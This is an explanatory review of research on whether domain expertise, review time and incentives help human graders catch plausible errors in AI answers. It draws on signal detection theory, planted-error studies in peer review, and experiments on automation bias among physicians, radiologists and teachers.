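# Do Expertise, Review Time and Incentives Protect Graders from Plausible AI Errors?

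## What checking a plausible answer involves and how it is measured

Graders are people who judge whether a piece of work, here usually an AI answer, is correct. People who build and use AI systems depend on them to produce feedback for training, score models on tests, and approve AI drafts before anyone acts on them. Grading is hard when an answer contains a plausible error, which is a mistake in fluent, well-organised text that looks right on a normal reading.

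*Advancing Multimodal Medical Capabilities of Gemini*, a paper Google published in May 2024, contains an example of a plausible error. One figure shows a report on a head CT scan written by a model from Med-Gemini, a family of medical AI models. The caption presents the report as a correct reading of an abnormal scan. The report lists an "old left basilar ganglia infarct", meaning damage from an old stroke, but the brain has no "basilar ganglia". The term combines the names of the basal ganglia, which help control movement, and the basilar artery, which supplies blood to the brainstem.

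The paper had more than 50 authors, and medical professionals reviewed it before publication. According to The Verge's *Google’s healthcare AI made up a body part* (2025), none of them caught the phrase, but Bryan Moore, a neurologist outside the company, did. Google calls it a misspelling that the model learned from its training data. Michael Pencina, the chief data scientist at Duke Health, thinks it more likely that the model made the term up. The phrase was wrong under either explanation. The next sentence of the AI report rules out any infarction, which might have seemed contradictory, though a radiologist could read it as ruling out only a new infarction.

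Nobody has explained why the reviewers missed the error. They may have known the anatomy but read too fast, or they may have seen no reason to look for mistakes in an example with "correct" in its caption. Would more knowledge, more time or a payment for each error have helped, and did the reviewers realize they were missing things? Both questions apply to anyone who grades AI answers, and answering them requires a clearer account of what checking involves.

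### Suspicion, investigation, decision

Catching an error takes three steps. The grader has to become suspicious of the answer, investigate it, for example by redoing a calculation or looking up a source, and then decide whether the evidence is strong enough to call it wrong. Failure at any step produces a miss, meaning a wrong answer that the grader passes as right, and the grade alone doesn't show which step failed.

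Fluent text can keep graders from noticing that an answer needs checking. The evaluators of AI answers in *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) relied heavily on surface cues such as length, formality and the number of citations. A language model can supply all of these as easily for a wrong answer as for a right one, so a grader who relies on them has no reason to look further. Knowing the field should help graders notice errors. In *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026), twelve people with teaching experience rated educational videos, one of which put DNA replication in the first stage of meiosis, when it actually happens before meiosis begins. All twelve accepted the explanation as essentially correct, though one commented that they lacked the knowledge to judge it. More time with the video would probably have helped that person little, unless they spent it looking up the subject.

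Looking things up can also fail. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave people long answers written by a 2023 version of GPT-4 and let them research the claims online. One group also got guidance from the same model on how to do the research. Both groups became more confident in the AI's answers, including the wrong ones. Recchia and colleagues suggest that the likely causes are automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it oneself) and confirmation bias (the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes). A grader who starts out thinking the answer is probably right, and searches with its wording in mind, can find a good deal of support for a false claim.

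Expertise could help at every step, since an expert may notice that something is off, know which claim to test, and feel entitled to overrule a confident answer. Time should matter most for the investigation, although a second reading may also raise a doubt that the first did not. Pay adds no knowledge, but it can increase effort. It can also change the decision, since a grader who earns something for each error found has a reason to flag on thinner evidence. A greater willingness to flag could be mistaken for better checking, so researchers have to measure the two separately.

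### Planted errors, hits and false alarms

When a grader finds six errors in an ordinary batch of answers, nobody knows how many more the grader missed. To measure this, researchers deliberately insert errors into material they believe to be sound and count how many the graders find. The hit rate is the share of wrong items that a grader flags as wrong.

Good planted errors are difficult to make. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) put 100 errors into ten psychology papers and ran the papers through AI reviewers. The AI models found nearly all the errors in the first set, so Litvak began deleting text as well as altering it, for instance by removing the sentence that explained how a study calculated its main measure. In the final version, the best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. All seven errors that every system missed were omissions. The study tested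 only AI reviewers, but human readers could also have trouble catching omissions, because there is no wrong sentence to notice.

Planted errors may not resemble natural ones, and, as Litvak notes, nobody knows how natural errors are distributed. *FindTheFlaws* (2025), a collection of flawed AI answers for research on oversight, partly avoids this problem by including mistakes that models made unprompted and experts in the field confirmed. The collection also showed that the exact location of an error can be unclear even when the correct and flawed answers are side by side. This makes scoring difficult, because it can be unclear whether to count a hit when a grader objects to line 9 and the answer key lists line 7.

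A more basic problem is that a hit rate on its own means very little. A grader who flags everything has a hit rate of 100% and is useless. The missing number is the false alarm rate, the share of correct items that the grader flags as wrong. Litvak did not measure it, and the results show why that matters. The system that caught 71 errors made 512 comments in all, while the one that caught 30 made 125. Some of the gap may reflect better judgement and some may reflect sheer volume, and without knowing how many of the other comments were sound, there is no way to divide it up. (Volume is clearly not everything, since another configuration of the top model made 704 comments and caught only 66.)

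### Sensitivity and the criterion

Signal detection theory is the standard tool for separating good judgement from readiness to flag answers as wrong. Psychologists developed it for tasks such as hearing a faint tone in noise. In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) proposed applying it to people who look for errors in AI output.

The theory assumes that each item gives the grader some amount of evidence that it is wrong. Wrong items give more evidence on average, but the amount varies, so some correct items look more suspicious than some wrong ones. The amounts for correct and wrong items form two overlapping bell curves, which have the same width in the simplest version of the theory. The grader sets a threshold and flags every item with evidence above it.

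Two numbers then describe the grader. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the centres of the curves. It measures how well the grader tells wrong items from right ones, regardless of how readily they flag items. The criterion, c, is how much suspicion the grader needs before flagging an item, measured from the midpoint between the curves, so a grader with a higher c flags fewer items.

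Both are calculated from the hit rate and the false alarm rate using a function called z, which turns a proportion into a position on a bell curve. The value z(p) is the point with a share p of the area under the curve below it, measured in standard deviations (the usual unit of spread) from the centre. Half of the area lies below the centre, so z(0.50) is 0. About 84% lies below the point one standard deviation above the centre, so z(0.84) is about 1 and, by symmetry, z(0.16) is about −1.

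Now put the centre of the correct items at 0, the centre of the wrong items at d′, and the threshold at t. The false alarm rate is the share of correct items above t, which makes z(false alarm rate) equal to −t. The hit rate is the share of wrong items above t, which makes z(hit rate) equal to d′ − t. Subtract, and t drops out:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

The midpoint between the curves is at d′/2, so the criterion is t − d′/2, which works out as:

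c = −½[z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

*Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) is a standard reference for these calculations. A grader who guesses has a d′ of 0. A grader with a c of 0 misses wrong items at the same rate as they flag correct ones. The formulas fail when a rate is 0% or 100%, because z is then infinite, so researchers with small samples usually adjust the counts slightly.

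Measuring both d′ and c is useful because one can change without the other. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, asked 290 members of the public whether a given theme was present in sets of 16 words. Some worked alone and others had an AI adviser that was right 70% of the time. The adviser's recommendations had no significant effect on d′ or overall accuracy, but they lowered c, so people accepted a theme on weaker evidence. People who knew more about the task had a higher d′ and about the same c. This is only a hint that knowledge improves discrimination without protecting a person's threshold from the AI's influence, because the knowledge concerned word puzzles and a "hit" meant spotting a real theme, not catching an AI error.

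### A worked example

The experiment by Dong and colleagues comes closer to grading AI answers. It used EduPanel, an AI judge that scores a teaching video from 1 to 5 on ten aspects, such as factual accuracy and pacing, and gives reasons. The twelve experts first scored twelve videos on their own. They then saw the AI's scores and reasons, rated their agreement with each on a five-point scale, and could revise their own scores. Dong and colleagues had changed some of the AI's scores by two points or more. They warned the experts that the AI could be wrong but didn't tell them about the changes.

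After screening, 26 planted errors remained, to set against 80 AI scores that were correct, meaning within a point of the reference score. An agreement rating of 1 or 2 counted as a flag. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and flagged 10% of the correct scores. With twelve experts judging every item, that comes to roughly these numbers of verdicts:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
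| Planted errors | 137 (hits) | 175 (misses) | 312 |
| Correct scores | 96 (false alarms) | 864 | 960 |

Since z(0.44) is about −0.15 and z(0.10) about −1.28:

d′ = −0.15 − (−1.28) = 1.13

c = −½[−0.15 + (−1.28)] ≈ 0.72

A d′ of 1.13 is well above guessing but far from reliable. As a rough check, Dong and colleagues also calculated how often a planted error drew less agreement than a correct score. They got 77%, close to the figure of about 79% that two bell curves 1.13 standard deviations apart would give.

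The positive c means that the experts leaned toward accepting the AI's scores. With the same d′ and a c of 0, they would have caught about 71% of the planted errors but also flagged about 29% of the correct scores. A fair part of their misses therefore reflects their threshold for flagging a score rather than an inability to detect the errors. Whether a lower threshold would be better depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is and how common errors are.

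The experts caught bigger errors more often, flagging 29% of the planted scores that were two points off, 41% of those three points off and 55% of those four points off. With a false-alarm rate of 10%, these correspond to d′ values of about 0.73, 1.05 and 1.41. A four-point change on a five-point scale swaps the best possible score for the worst, or the reverse, yet the experts still passed 45% of these. Some of those passes probably reflected indecision rather than agreement, because a neutral rating of 3 counted as a pass.

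Dong and colleagues also conclude that experts often recognised a bad AI score without revising their own. Experts changed their own score almost as often when the AI's score was correct (17% of cases) as when it was a planted error (21%). This can be reasonable, because an expert who already had a sensible score had no reason to change it after seeing a bad one from the AI. But the final scores alone would show almost no trace of the detection, which is a good argument for asking graders to judge the AI's work as well as give their own answer.

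The 44% detection rate may be too high for most graders of AI answers, who have less to go on than these experts did. The experts had just scored the same videos themselves, so they could compare their own scores with the AI's, and they had instructions to verify. On the other hand, the errors may have been harder to detect than in other tasks, because the videos left plenty of room for honest disagreement and the experts' own first scores agreed only moderately with one another. A single researcher set the reference scores after seeing the AI's comments, but four other ways of setting them, all without the AI, gave nearly the same detection result. The experiment provides good evidence about whether people notice a bad AI judgement, but very little about what expertise adds, because the screening removed any planted error that took outside knowledge to spot.

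### Direct and indirect evidence

Despite its limits, this is direct evidence, because people judged AI output and the researchers knew which parts were wrong. The online research experiment by Recchia and colleagues is also direct evidence. Studies of other checking tasks provide indirect evidence. They include studies of mathematicians reading proofs, referees reading manuscripts, radiologists reading scans, programmers inspecting code, and volunteers searching for a target on a screen. Litvak's results are also indirect, but because no human did the checking.

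Applying indirect findings to AI grading requires an argument that the tasks are similar, and that argument is stronger for some steps of checking than for others. A radiologist who overlooks a nodule and a grader who reads past a false sentence have both failed to become suspicious, so the two cases are partly comparable. Unlike the nodule, though, the false sentence is surrounded by persuasive prose. A referee may treat clumsy writing as a sign of careless work, but a grader of AI answers mostly cannot, because the wrong answers are as well written as the right ones.

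## How much domain knowledge helps in finding errors

Someone who knows a subject has the facts needed to catch many errors in it, but often those facts don't come to mind during reading. The best-known demonstration comes from Erickson and Mattson (1981), who asked volunteers how many animals of each kind Moses took onto the ark. People usually answer two, even though they know the ark was Noah's. Psychologists call this failure to use stored knowledge "knowledge neglect", and the question gave the Moses illusion its name.

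The usual explanation is partial matching, in which readers accept a sentence if its gist roughly fits something they know, without checking each word against memory. Moses fits well enough in Noah's place because both are Old Testament leaders whose stories involve water. The illusion disappears when the question names Nixon instead. *Moses Illusions, Fast and Slow* (2025) also attributes the effect to closeness in meaning between the wrong word and the right one, and similar-sounding names make it stronger. Ease of reading also matters. Song and Schwarz (2008) found that fewer people fell for the Moses question when the font was hard to read.

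The "basilar ganglia" error in Google's Med-Gemini paper fits this pattern. The phrase sounds like "basal ganglia" and appeared where a doctor would expect that term, so a reviewer who knew the anatomy could still miss the error. This is an argument by analogy, and all the evidence about human readers in this section is indirect, because none of them were checking AI output.

### Known facts that readers fail to use

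Repetition can also make people miss errors they know enough to catch. People tend to believe a statement more if they have seen it before, which is called the illusory truth effect. This is probably because familiar statements are easier to read, and people take that ease (or "fluency") as a sign of truth. Researchers long assumed that the effect occurred only when people were unsure whether a statement was true. Fazio and colleagues (2015) tested this assumption in *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth* and found that repetition made people more likely to believe a falsehood even when a separate test showed that they knew the right answer.

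They compared two accounts of how this happens. Take a reader who is judging a false statement. Let K be the chance that the reader retrieves the fact that refutes it, F the chance that the statement reads easily enough for the reader to accept it on that ground, and G the chance that the reader guesses "true" when there is nothing else to go on. If knowledge comes first, fluency and guessing matter only when retrieval fails:

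P(accept) = (1 − K) × [F + (1 − F) × G]

If fluency comes first, the reader consults memory only when the statement doesn't already feel true:

P(accept) = F + (1 − F) × (1 − K) × G

With the made-up values K = 0.8, F = 0.3 and G = 0.5, the reader accepts the falsehood 13% of the time if they rely on knowledge before fluency, and 37% of the time if they rely on fluency first. With perfect recall (K = 1), a reader who relies on knowledge first would never accept the falsehood, but one who relies on fluency first would still accept it 30% of the time.

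Fazio and colleagues' data favoured the fluency-first model, which would be bad news for anyone relying on expert graders. *Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (2025) disputes that conclusion, arguing that a false statement is a poorer cue to memory than a true one because it has less in common with what the reader remembers. Once the knowledge-first model allows for this, the two models explain seven earlier datasets about equally well. In a new experiment with 198 people, the knowledge-first model fitted well and the fluency-first model poorly. Repetition had some effect on blatant falsehoods, but less than on plausible ones.

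A second experiment, with 126 students, tested the effect of prompting relevant knowledge. Students saw a hint before each statement, but only some hints were relevant. For example, the relevant hint for the claim that a helicopter is an airplane without an engine was that helicopters require fuel while gliders do not. Relevant hints nearly doubled the separation between judgements of true and false statements, from 2.21 to 4.13 in standardised units. Some hints nearly give the answer away, so the gain doesn't measure retrieval alone. Still, knowledge seems to work once it comes to mind. The weak point is whether it comes to mind (K), which depends on the wording of the statement as well as on what the reader knows.

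Experts should have a higher K in their own field. Cantor and Marsh (2017) tested this in *Expertise effects in the Moses illusion* with graduate students in biology and history, who answered questions from both fields while watching for errors. One question asked in which US state the forty-niners were searching for oil (they were searching for gold). The students missed fewer errors in their own field and were less likely to repeat those errors later. But they still missed some, even when the wrong words were bold and underlined. They presumably read words like "oil" and accepted them, since an underlined word is hard to skip by accident.

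### Flaws that impress outsiders

Expertise looks much more protective in other experiments. In *The nonsense math effect*, Eriksson (2012) showed 200 people with postgraduate degrees two research abstracts, one from evolutionary anthropology and one from sociology. One abstract, chosen at random, ended with an extra sentence containing an equation from an unrelated paper on reaction times. The equation's symbols corresponded to nothing in either abstract. Participants rated the quality of both pieces of research from 0 to 100, and Eriksson calculated how much higher they rated the one with the equation.

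| Field of degree | People | Average advantage from the equation (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science, technology | 69 | −1.3 |
| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 |
| Humanities, social science | 84 | 6.6 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | 13.9 |

The equation impressed people with degrees in the humanities, social science or education, but not those trained in science and technology. The medical group had only sixteen people, too few to say much about. General experience of reading research was no substitute for training, as the effect was at least as strong among people who had read more than 100 research reports as among those who had read 10 to 100.

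Eriksson showed that the equation didn't impress the scientists, but the −1.3 isn't good evidence that they caught the error. A reader who recognised the equation as nonsense had good reason to mark the abstract down, and on average the scientists barely did. They may have skipped the equation or assumed that the full paper would explain it.

Weisberg and colleagues (2008), in *The seductive allure of neuroscience explanations*, ran a similar test with explanations of psychological findings. One finding was the "curse of knowledge", the tendency of people who know a fact to overestimate how many others know it. A good explanation was that people have trouble switching to someone else's point of view. A bad one merely restated the finding, saying that people make more mistakes when judging what others know. Some versions added that brain scans pointed to circuitry in the frontal lobe, which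 explained nothing further. This addition raised the ratings that 81 novices and 22 students in a cognitive neuroscience class gave to bad explanations. It did not raise the ratings that 48 neuroscience experts gave to bad explanations, and it lowered their ratings of good ones.

In *Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect in a classroom experiment*, Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues (2024) repeated the test online with 430 people, from those without a high school diploma to neuroscience professors. Irrelevant neuroscience again appealed mainly to people with less expertise, but more expert participants were not significantly better at telling good explanations from bad ones. On a scale from −3 to +3, good explanations averaged 0.89 and bad ones 0.20, and some experts rated explanations that explained nothing 2 or 3. Only 84 participants had a doctorate or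 an academic post in neuroscience or a related field, so the experiment could have missed a modest expert advantage. In an earlier study that Väth and colleagues cite, experts clearly separated the two kinds, rating good explanations 1.53 on average and bad ones −0.66.

The bias that expertise guards against may be fairly small. A meta-analysis of 60 experiments, also cited by Väth and colleagues, found that irrelevant neuroscience had a mild effect on laypeople. *Does Reductive Information Increase Satisfaction With Scientific Explanations?* (2025) reports three preregistered experiments that failed to reproduce a related effect, in which people find an explanation more convincing when it includes irrelevant jargon from a more basic science, such as chemistry terms in a biological explanation.

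### Errors that fit and errors that stand out

Knowledge helped in Cantor and Marsh's experiment, as it did in Eriksson's and Weisberg's, but it left more of the problem unsolved. This is probably because of the kind of flaw involved, not because biology and history students know less about their fields.

The word "oil" is the only error in its sentence, and it is closely related to "gold", since people have rushed to dig for both. The reader needs one specific fact to notice the error, and nothing else in the sentence brings that fact to mind. By contrast, an equation at the end of a sociology abstract stands out, so the reader has to decide what to make of it. Readers with the training to evaluate it can do so, while others fall back on their respect for mathematics.

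The difference may be partly due to how the studies measured success. Cantor and Marsh counted the specific errors each student caught, while Eriksson and Weisberg compared average ratings, which can come out right even if nobody has identified the flaw. The instructions don't explain the difference, because Cantor and Marsh told their students to look for errors.

AI answers can contain both kinds of error. One kind is technical vocabulary that pads out a weak argument, and an expert should be hard to impress with that. The other is a small change, such as a drug name that is one syllable off or a theorem with one condition altered, which is much more like the "oil" example.

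### Planted errors in journal manuscripts

Peer review is more like grading than answering trivia questions is, because reviewers read long technical texts in their own field and look for faults. Medical journals have sent reviewers manuscripts with planted errors several times.

In *Who reviews the reviewers?*, Baxt and colleagues (1998) sent reviewers for the *Annals of Emergency Medicine* a report of a fictitious migraine treatment trial, into which they had put 10 major and 13 minor errors. The 203 who returned a review found about a third of the major errors, and 68% didn't realise that the results failed to support the conclusions. Godlee and colleagues (1998) took a paper that the *BMJ*, a British medical journal, had accepted but not yet published, and added eight weaknesses in its methods, analysis and interpretation. The 221 reviewers who responded found two on average. Hiding the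 authors' identities or asking reviewers to sign their reports made no real difference.

Schroter and colleagues (2008) found that training reviewers had only small effects, according to a summary of the trial quoted on the economist Chris Blattman's blog. The researchers randomly assigned 607 *BMJ* reviewers to face-to-face training, a self-taught package or no training. Every reviewer received the same three papers, each with nine major and five minor errors in its methods. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 major errors in the first paper, before any training, then 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third.

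| Experiment | Reviewers | Major errors planted | Average share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baxt and colleagues | 203 | 10 | about 34% |
| Godlee and colleagues | 221 | 8 | about 25% |
| Schroter and colleagues | 607 | 9 per paper | 29%, 30% and 33% |

These figures may understate what the reviewers noticed, because a reviewer who has found one fatal flaw has little reason to list others when advising an editor. But this can't explain why, in the experiment by Baxt and colleagues, reviewers who recommended acceptance reported only 17% of the major errors, against 39% for those who recommended rejection.

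In the experiments, qualified reviewers missed most of the errors planted in a manuscript. No novices reviewed the same papers, so we can't tell how much the reviewers' qualifications helped. The experiments also report only hit rates, so we can't tell whether reviewers couldn't distinguish errors from correct material or were reluctant to report them.

### Experience and credentials

One study in the Peer Review Congress' *1997 Abstracts* (1997) used ratings by editors and authors to compare 286 pairs of reviews. Reviewers with training in epidemiology or statistics scored a quarter of a standard deviation higher than the others. Academic position, a doctorate and the number of papers refereed per year had no detectable effect, and older reviewers scored lower. The ratings measured the general quality of a review, not the errors it caught, but they suggest that knowledge of methods matters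 more than seniority. Yet in a survey from the same collection, editors of clinical journals said that when choosing reviewers, they cared more about expertise in the subject than in research methods.

Practice doesn't seem to help much either. Science News' *Peer review* describes how Michael Callaham, the editor of the *Annals of Emergency Medicine*, studied everyone who reviewed more than one paper for the journal between March 1994 and November 2008. Their reviews got worse over time, and reviewers differed mainly in how fast they declined. This could reflect falling effort more than falling skill, since a reviewer who has become busier may know as much as ever. Reviewers also rarely learn which errors they missed, so they have little to learn from.

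Software studies can score reviewers against a clearer answer key. In *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review*, Edmundson and colleagues (2013) hired 30 developers to examine a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. Nobody found all seven, and more experienced developers were not reliably more accurate. Developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones, so they probably differed partly in how readily they reported a flaw. With only 30 developers, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit of experience. Even so, years on the job seem a poor basis for choosing people to find a particular kind of flaw.

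### AI reviewers on planted errors

AI reviewers have caught a much larger share of errors than the journal reviewers did. In Litvak's test, the best system caught 71 of 100 errors, and all the systems together caught 93. The gain came from combining different systems, since running the same model three times found no additional errors.

The 71% and the medical reviewers' roughly 30% don't show whether AI systems or people are better at finding errors, because the AI systems read psychology papers with a different set of errors and no human reviewers took the test. The best system also made about 51 comments per paper, far more than an editor would expect from a person, and its false alarm rate is unknown. An AI model matched the comments to planted errors, and Litvak only spot-checked the results.

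Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in 30 recent preprints, half from astrophysics and half from machine learning. They gave twelve AI reviewers both the altered papers and clean copies, which let them measure false alarms. The best system caught 71% of the errors in astrophysics, and a different one caught 81% in machine learning. Most systems had false-positive rates below 10% on the clean copies, so the high detection rates don't come simply from flagging everything. AI models did most of the judging, with mechanical checks for the mathematics and the numbers.

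Two of the twelve were small models trained specifically for reviewing, one of them on about 79,000 reviews from machine-learning conferences. Both caught less than 3% of the errors, even in machine-learning papers. Their small size may explain this, but the result shows that training on many reviews does not necessarily make a model good at finding errors.

### Which errors expertise exposes

Expertise helps most when an error contradicts facts or methods the reader already knows. In the trial by Schroter and colleagues, the error that reviewers caught most often in all three papers was biased randomisation, a faulty way of assigning patients to treatments. Anyone trained in clinical trials knows how randomisation should work and could compare that with the procedure described in the paper. Even so, many qualified reviewers missed the error. Over 60% of those who rejected the papers identified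 it, compared with fewer than 40% of those who didn't reject them.

Omissions are harder to find, because nothing in the text conflicts with what the expert knows. Litvak removed the details of preregistration (an advance public record of a study's plan) from one of the papers in his test, along with the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures. Without these, readers can't rule out that the researchers tried many analyses and published the one that worked. None of the AI systems raised the issue, though Litvak thinks a careful reviewer would have.

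Human reviewers and editors do ask for missing information. Another study in the Peer Review Congress abstracts examined 206 changes made to seven medical articles between submission and publication. 46% of the changes were made because the article gave too little information, and only 7% because it was inaccurate. But the 46% covers only omissions that somebody noticed, and nobody knows how many remained. A reviewer with a checklist or a firm idea of what a complete report contains can look for what is absent, but knowing the facts of the field doesn't provide either.

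If a paper misreports what an earlier study found, the claim may still be plausible, and a reader who doesn't know the study has nothing to compare it with. When Zubeldia and colleagues tested AI systems on astrophysics papers, the one system that had to retrieve and read the cited papers caught 47% of the citation errors, while no other system caught more than 27%. On machine learning papers, that system caught 53%, while three systems without the requirement caught 58% to 60%, apparently because the models had already learned the literature.

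The same probably holds for people. A specialist may remember what a well-known paper in their field found, but outside that field even a distinguished scientist has to open the source. Opening it doesn't guarantee that they will catch the error, since the system that always opened the source still missed more than half of the false citations in astrophysics.

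## What happens when professionals review faulty AI advice

When an AI system has already offered a diagnosis, doctors tend to check whether it is right instead of working out for themselves what is wrong with the patient. This is easier, but it makes the AI's answer the starting point. The Medical Republic's *Do AI doctors dream of electric patients?* describes an X-ray experiment in which physicians failed to filter out inaccurate advice. The researchers attributed this failure to physicians testing the diagnosis they received instead of searching for their own evidence.

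Graders of AI answers are nearly always in this position. Experiments that give professionals faulty AI advice are therefore direct evidence about grading, although in most, the professionals gave their own diagnosis or mark rather than judging the AI's.

### How an answer influences its own review

Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. A teacher who would have given an essay 8 out of 10 might give it 7 after seeing that someone else gave it 5. An answer from any source can cause anchoring, whereas automation bias is specific to machines. A wrong answer from an AI system can cause both.

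A ready answer also replaces work the grader would otherwise have done. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, quotes Skitka and colleagues, who argued that people given automated cues are less likely to look for other information or think hard about the information they have. AHRQ, the US agency for research on health care quality, warns that a plausible suggestion can also keep clinicians from considering less common diagnoses.

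AI answers usually come with a supporting explanation. In *AI Transparency Paradox*, Khanna, Wang and colleagues gave 257 medical students AI advice on diagnoses, with or without an explanation, and paid them based on their results. Explanations raised accuracy by 4.3 percentage points when the advice was right and lowered it by 4.6 points when it was wrong.

On those figures, explanations improve average accuracy whenever the AI is right more than about 52% of the time, so a hospital might reasonably want them. But a grader's job is to catch wrong answers, and explanations make graders worse at that.

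### Doctors with flawed ChatGPT advice

The closest test of whether training protects professionals is a trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. For *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) recruited 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. The course covered what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically.

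Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, as well as conventional resources. Half of the physicians received unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases. Three physicians who didn't know which group was which then scored the answers on the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps.

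| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points |

The trial was small, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference in scores runs from 8.3 to 19.7 points, so the difference is probably not due to chance.

The averages in the second column include three cases with sound advice, so they probably understate the effect of the bad advice. If the physicians did as well on the sound cases as the other group, their first-choice diagnosis was right in about 62% of the flawed ones (2 × 76.1 − 90.5). That would be a big drop from 90%, but they would still have often reached the right diagnosis despite the wrong advice.

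The 62% doesn't measure how often physicians caught the AI's errors. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, so some of the correct diagnoses may have come from physicians who never saw the error. The scoring also covered the physicians' own answers, not their opinion of the AI's, and as in the EduPanel experiment, final answers are a poor guide to what people noticed.

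The trial shows that 20 hours of training didn't make physicians immune to bad advice. It can't show whether the training helped, because every participant had it.

A more serious gap is that no group worked without AI, so the trial can't show how much of the difference came from flawed advice lowering scores and how much from error-free advice raising them. If the physicians would have scored 73% on their own, the flawed advice did no net harm and the error-free advice explains the whole difference. If they would have scored 85%, the error-free advice added nothing and the flawed advice caused the whole drop. Their unaided score would probably have been somewhere in between.

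Studies that compare professionals' performance with and without AI advice suggest that wrong advice makes them less accurate. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, an article on medical education, cites a simulated diagnosis study of 223 health professionals in which incorrect AI recommendations lowered accuracy significantly below the unaided baseline.

AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a July 2026 study in which ten readers examined mammograms without AI and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool that marked suspicious areas. The final test set contained 60 cases, including 14 cancers that the tool had missed. The median reader found 71% of those 14 cancers when working alone and 39% with the tool.

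Eye tracking showed that readers also looked at these cases a little less with the tool. They made 0.44 fixations per second instead of 0.47, and their fixations were slightly shorter. This fits the idea that the tool replaced some of their own searching, but such small changes seem unlikely to explain the loss of nearly half the cancers. Readers may well have looked at some of the tumours and dismissed them because the tool had not marked them.

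With the tool, readers also flagged fewer of the healthy cases it had wrongly marked, correctly clearing 39% of them compared with 21% without it. On one normal mammogram, the tool displayed three marks, yet the number of readers who flagged a problem fell from six to two. The marks' suspicion scores of 35%, 35% and 10% may have reassured readers more than alarmed them. Readers flagged less in both the cancer cases and these healthy cases, which suggests that part of the drop in cancers found came from a higher threshold for flagging a problem. All the readers did the unaided round first, so the order of the rounds could also have contributed.

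### Bad advice from people

In a reply to the ChatGPT trial, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu objected that wrong information from any source makes physicians perform worse. A wrong diagnosis from a respected colleague may have the same effect, and the trial did not compare wrong advice from ChatGPT with wrong advice from a colleague.

The objection affects the choice of remedy. A 2026 follow-up trial with 72 physicians tested a nudge, a small change in how a choice is presented. A nudge can target misplaced trust in AI, if that is the problem. But if a wrong suggestion is equally harmful whatever its source, it would make more sense for physicians to commit to a diagnosis before they see any suggestion.

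Testing the objection requires giving people the same wrong advice but attributing it to different sources. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) did this with 1,339 Greek teachers in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* Each teacher saw one student exercise with five answers and a suggested mark of 5 out of 10, attributed to either a colleague or an AI grader. In the harsh version, four of the answers were correct, so the fair mark was 8. In the lenient version, one was correct, so the fair mark was 2. The teachers then gave their own mark, and the researchers measured its distance from the fair one. A teacher who kept the 5 was 3 points off in either version.

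| Suggested mark | Average distance under human label | Average distance under AI label | Adjusted effect of AI label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh | 1.39 | 1.59 | +0.30 |
| Too lenient | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 (not significant) |

The main result is that the AI label made the distance 22% larger when the mark was harsh. The 22% is the adjusted effect of 0.30 divided by 1.39. The raw averages differ by only 0.20, or about 14%. For lenient marks, the label made no significant difference. That estimate is imprecise (confidence interval −0.63 to 0.41), but a direct comparison also found that the label mattered more for harsh marks than for lenient ones.

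Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu are therefore mostly right, at least about this task. Teachers left much of the error uncorrected even when they thought a colleague had made it, and the AI label increased the remaining error modestly, in one direction only. The experiment doesn't show how much of the remaining error was due to anchoring, because no teachers marked the exercise without a suggestion, and some might have chosen something other than 8 or 2 even without one.

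The study does show that people can fail to correct an error for reasons other than a lack of knowledge. The materials stated which of the five answers were correct, so any teacher could work out the fair mark by counting. Inattention probably explains some of the failures, because the only reward was a €0.50 charity donation per completed survey. But the researchers assigned the labels at random, so inattention alone can't explain why the AI label made a difference.

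Goulas and colleagues think teachers accepted the harsh AI marks because they saw the AI as competent. Their own data make this doubtful, because teachers rated the AI grader as less able than the human one in both versions. Teachers also gave these ratings after marking, so a teacher's decision about the mark may have influenced the rating.

### Experience in reading mammograms

The best-known comparison of experience levels predates most current AI systems. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious an image looks. A supposed AI system suggested a category for each mammogram. Its first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust it, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

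| Experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference to radiologists' accuracy when the AI's suggestions were correct. When the suggestions were wrong, very experienced radiologists were more than twice as accurate as inexperienced ones but still misread most of the mammograms.

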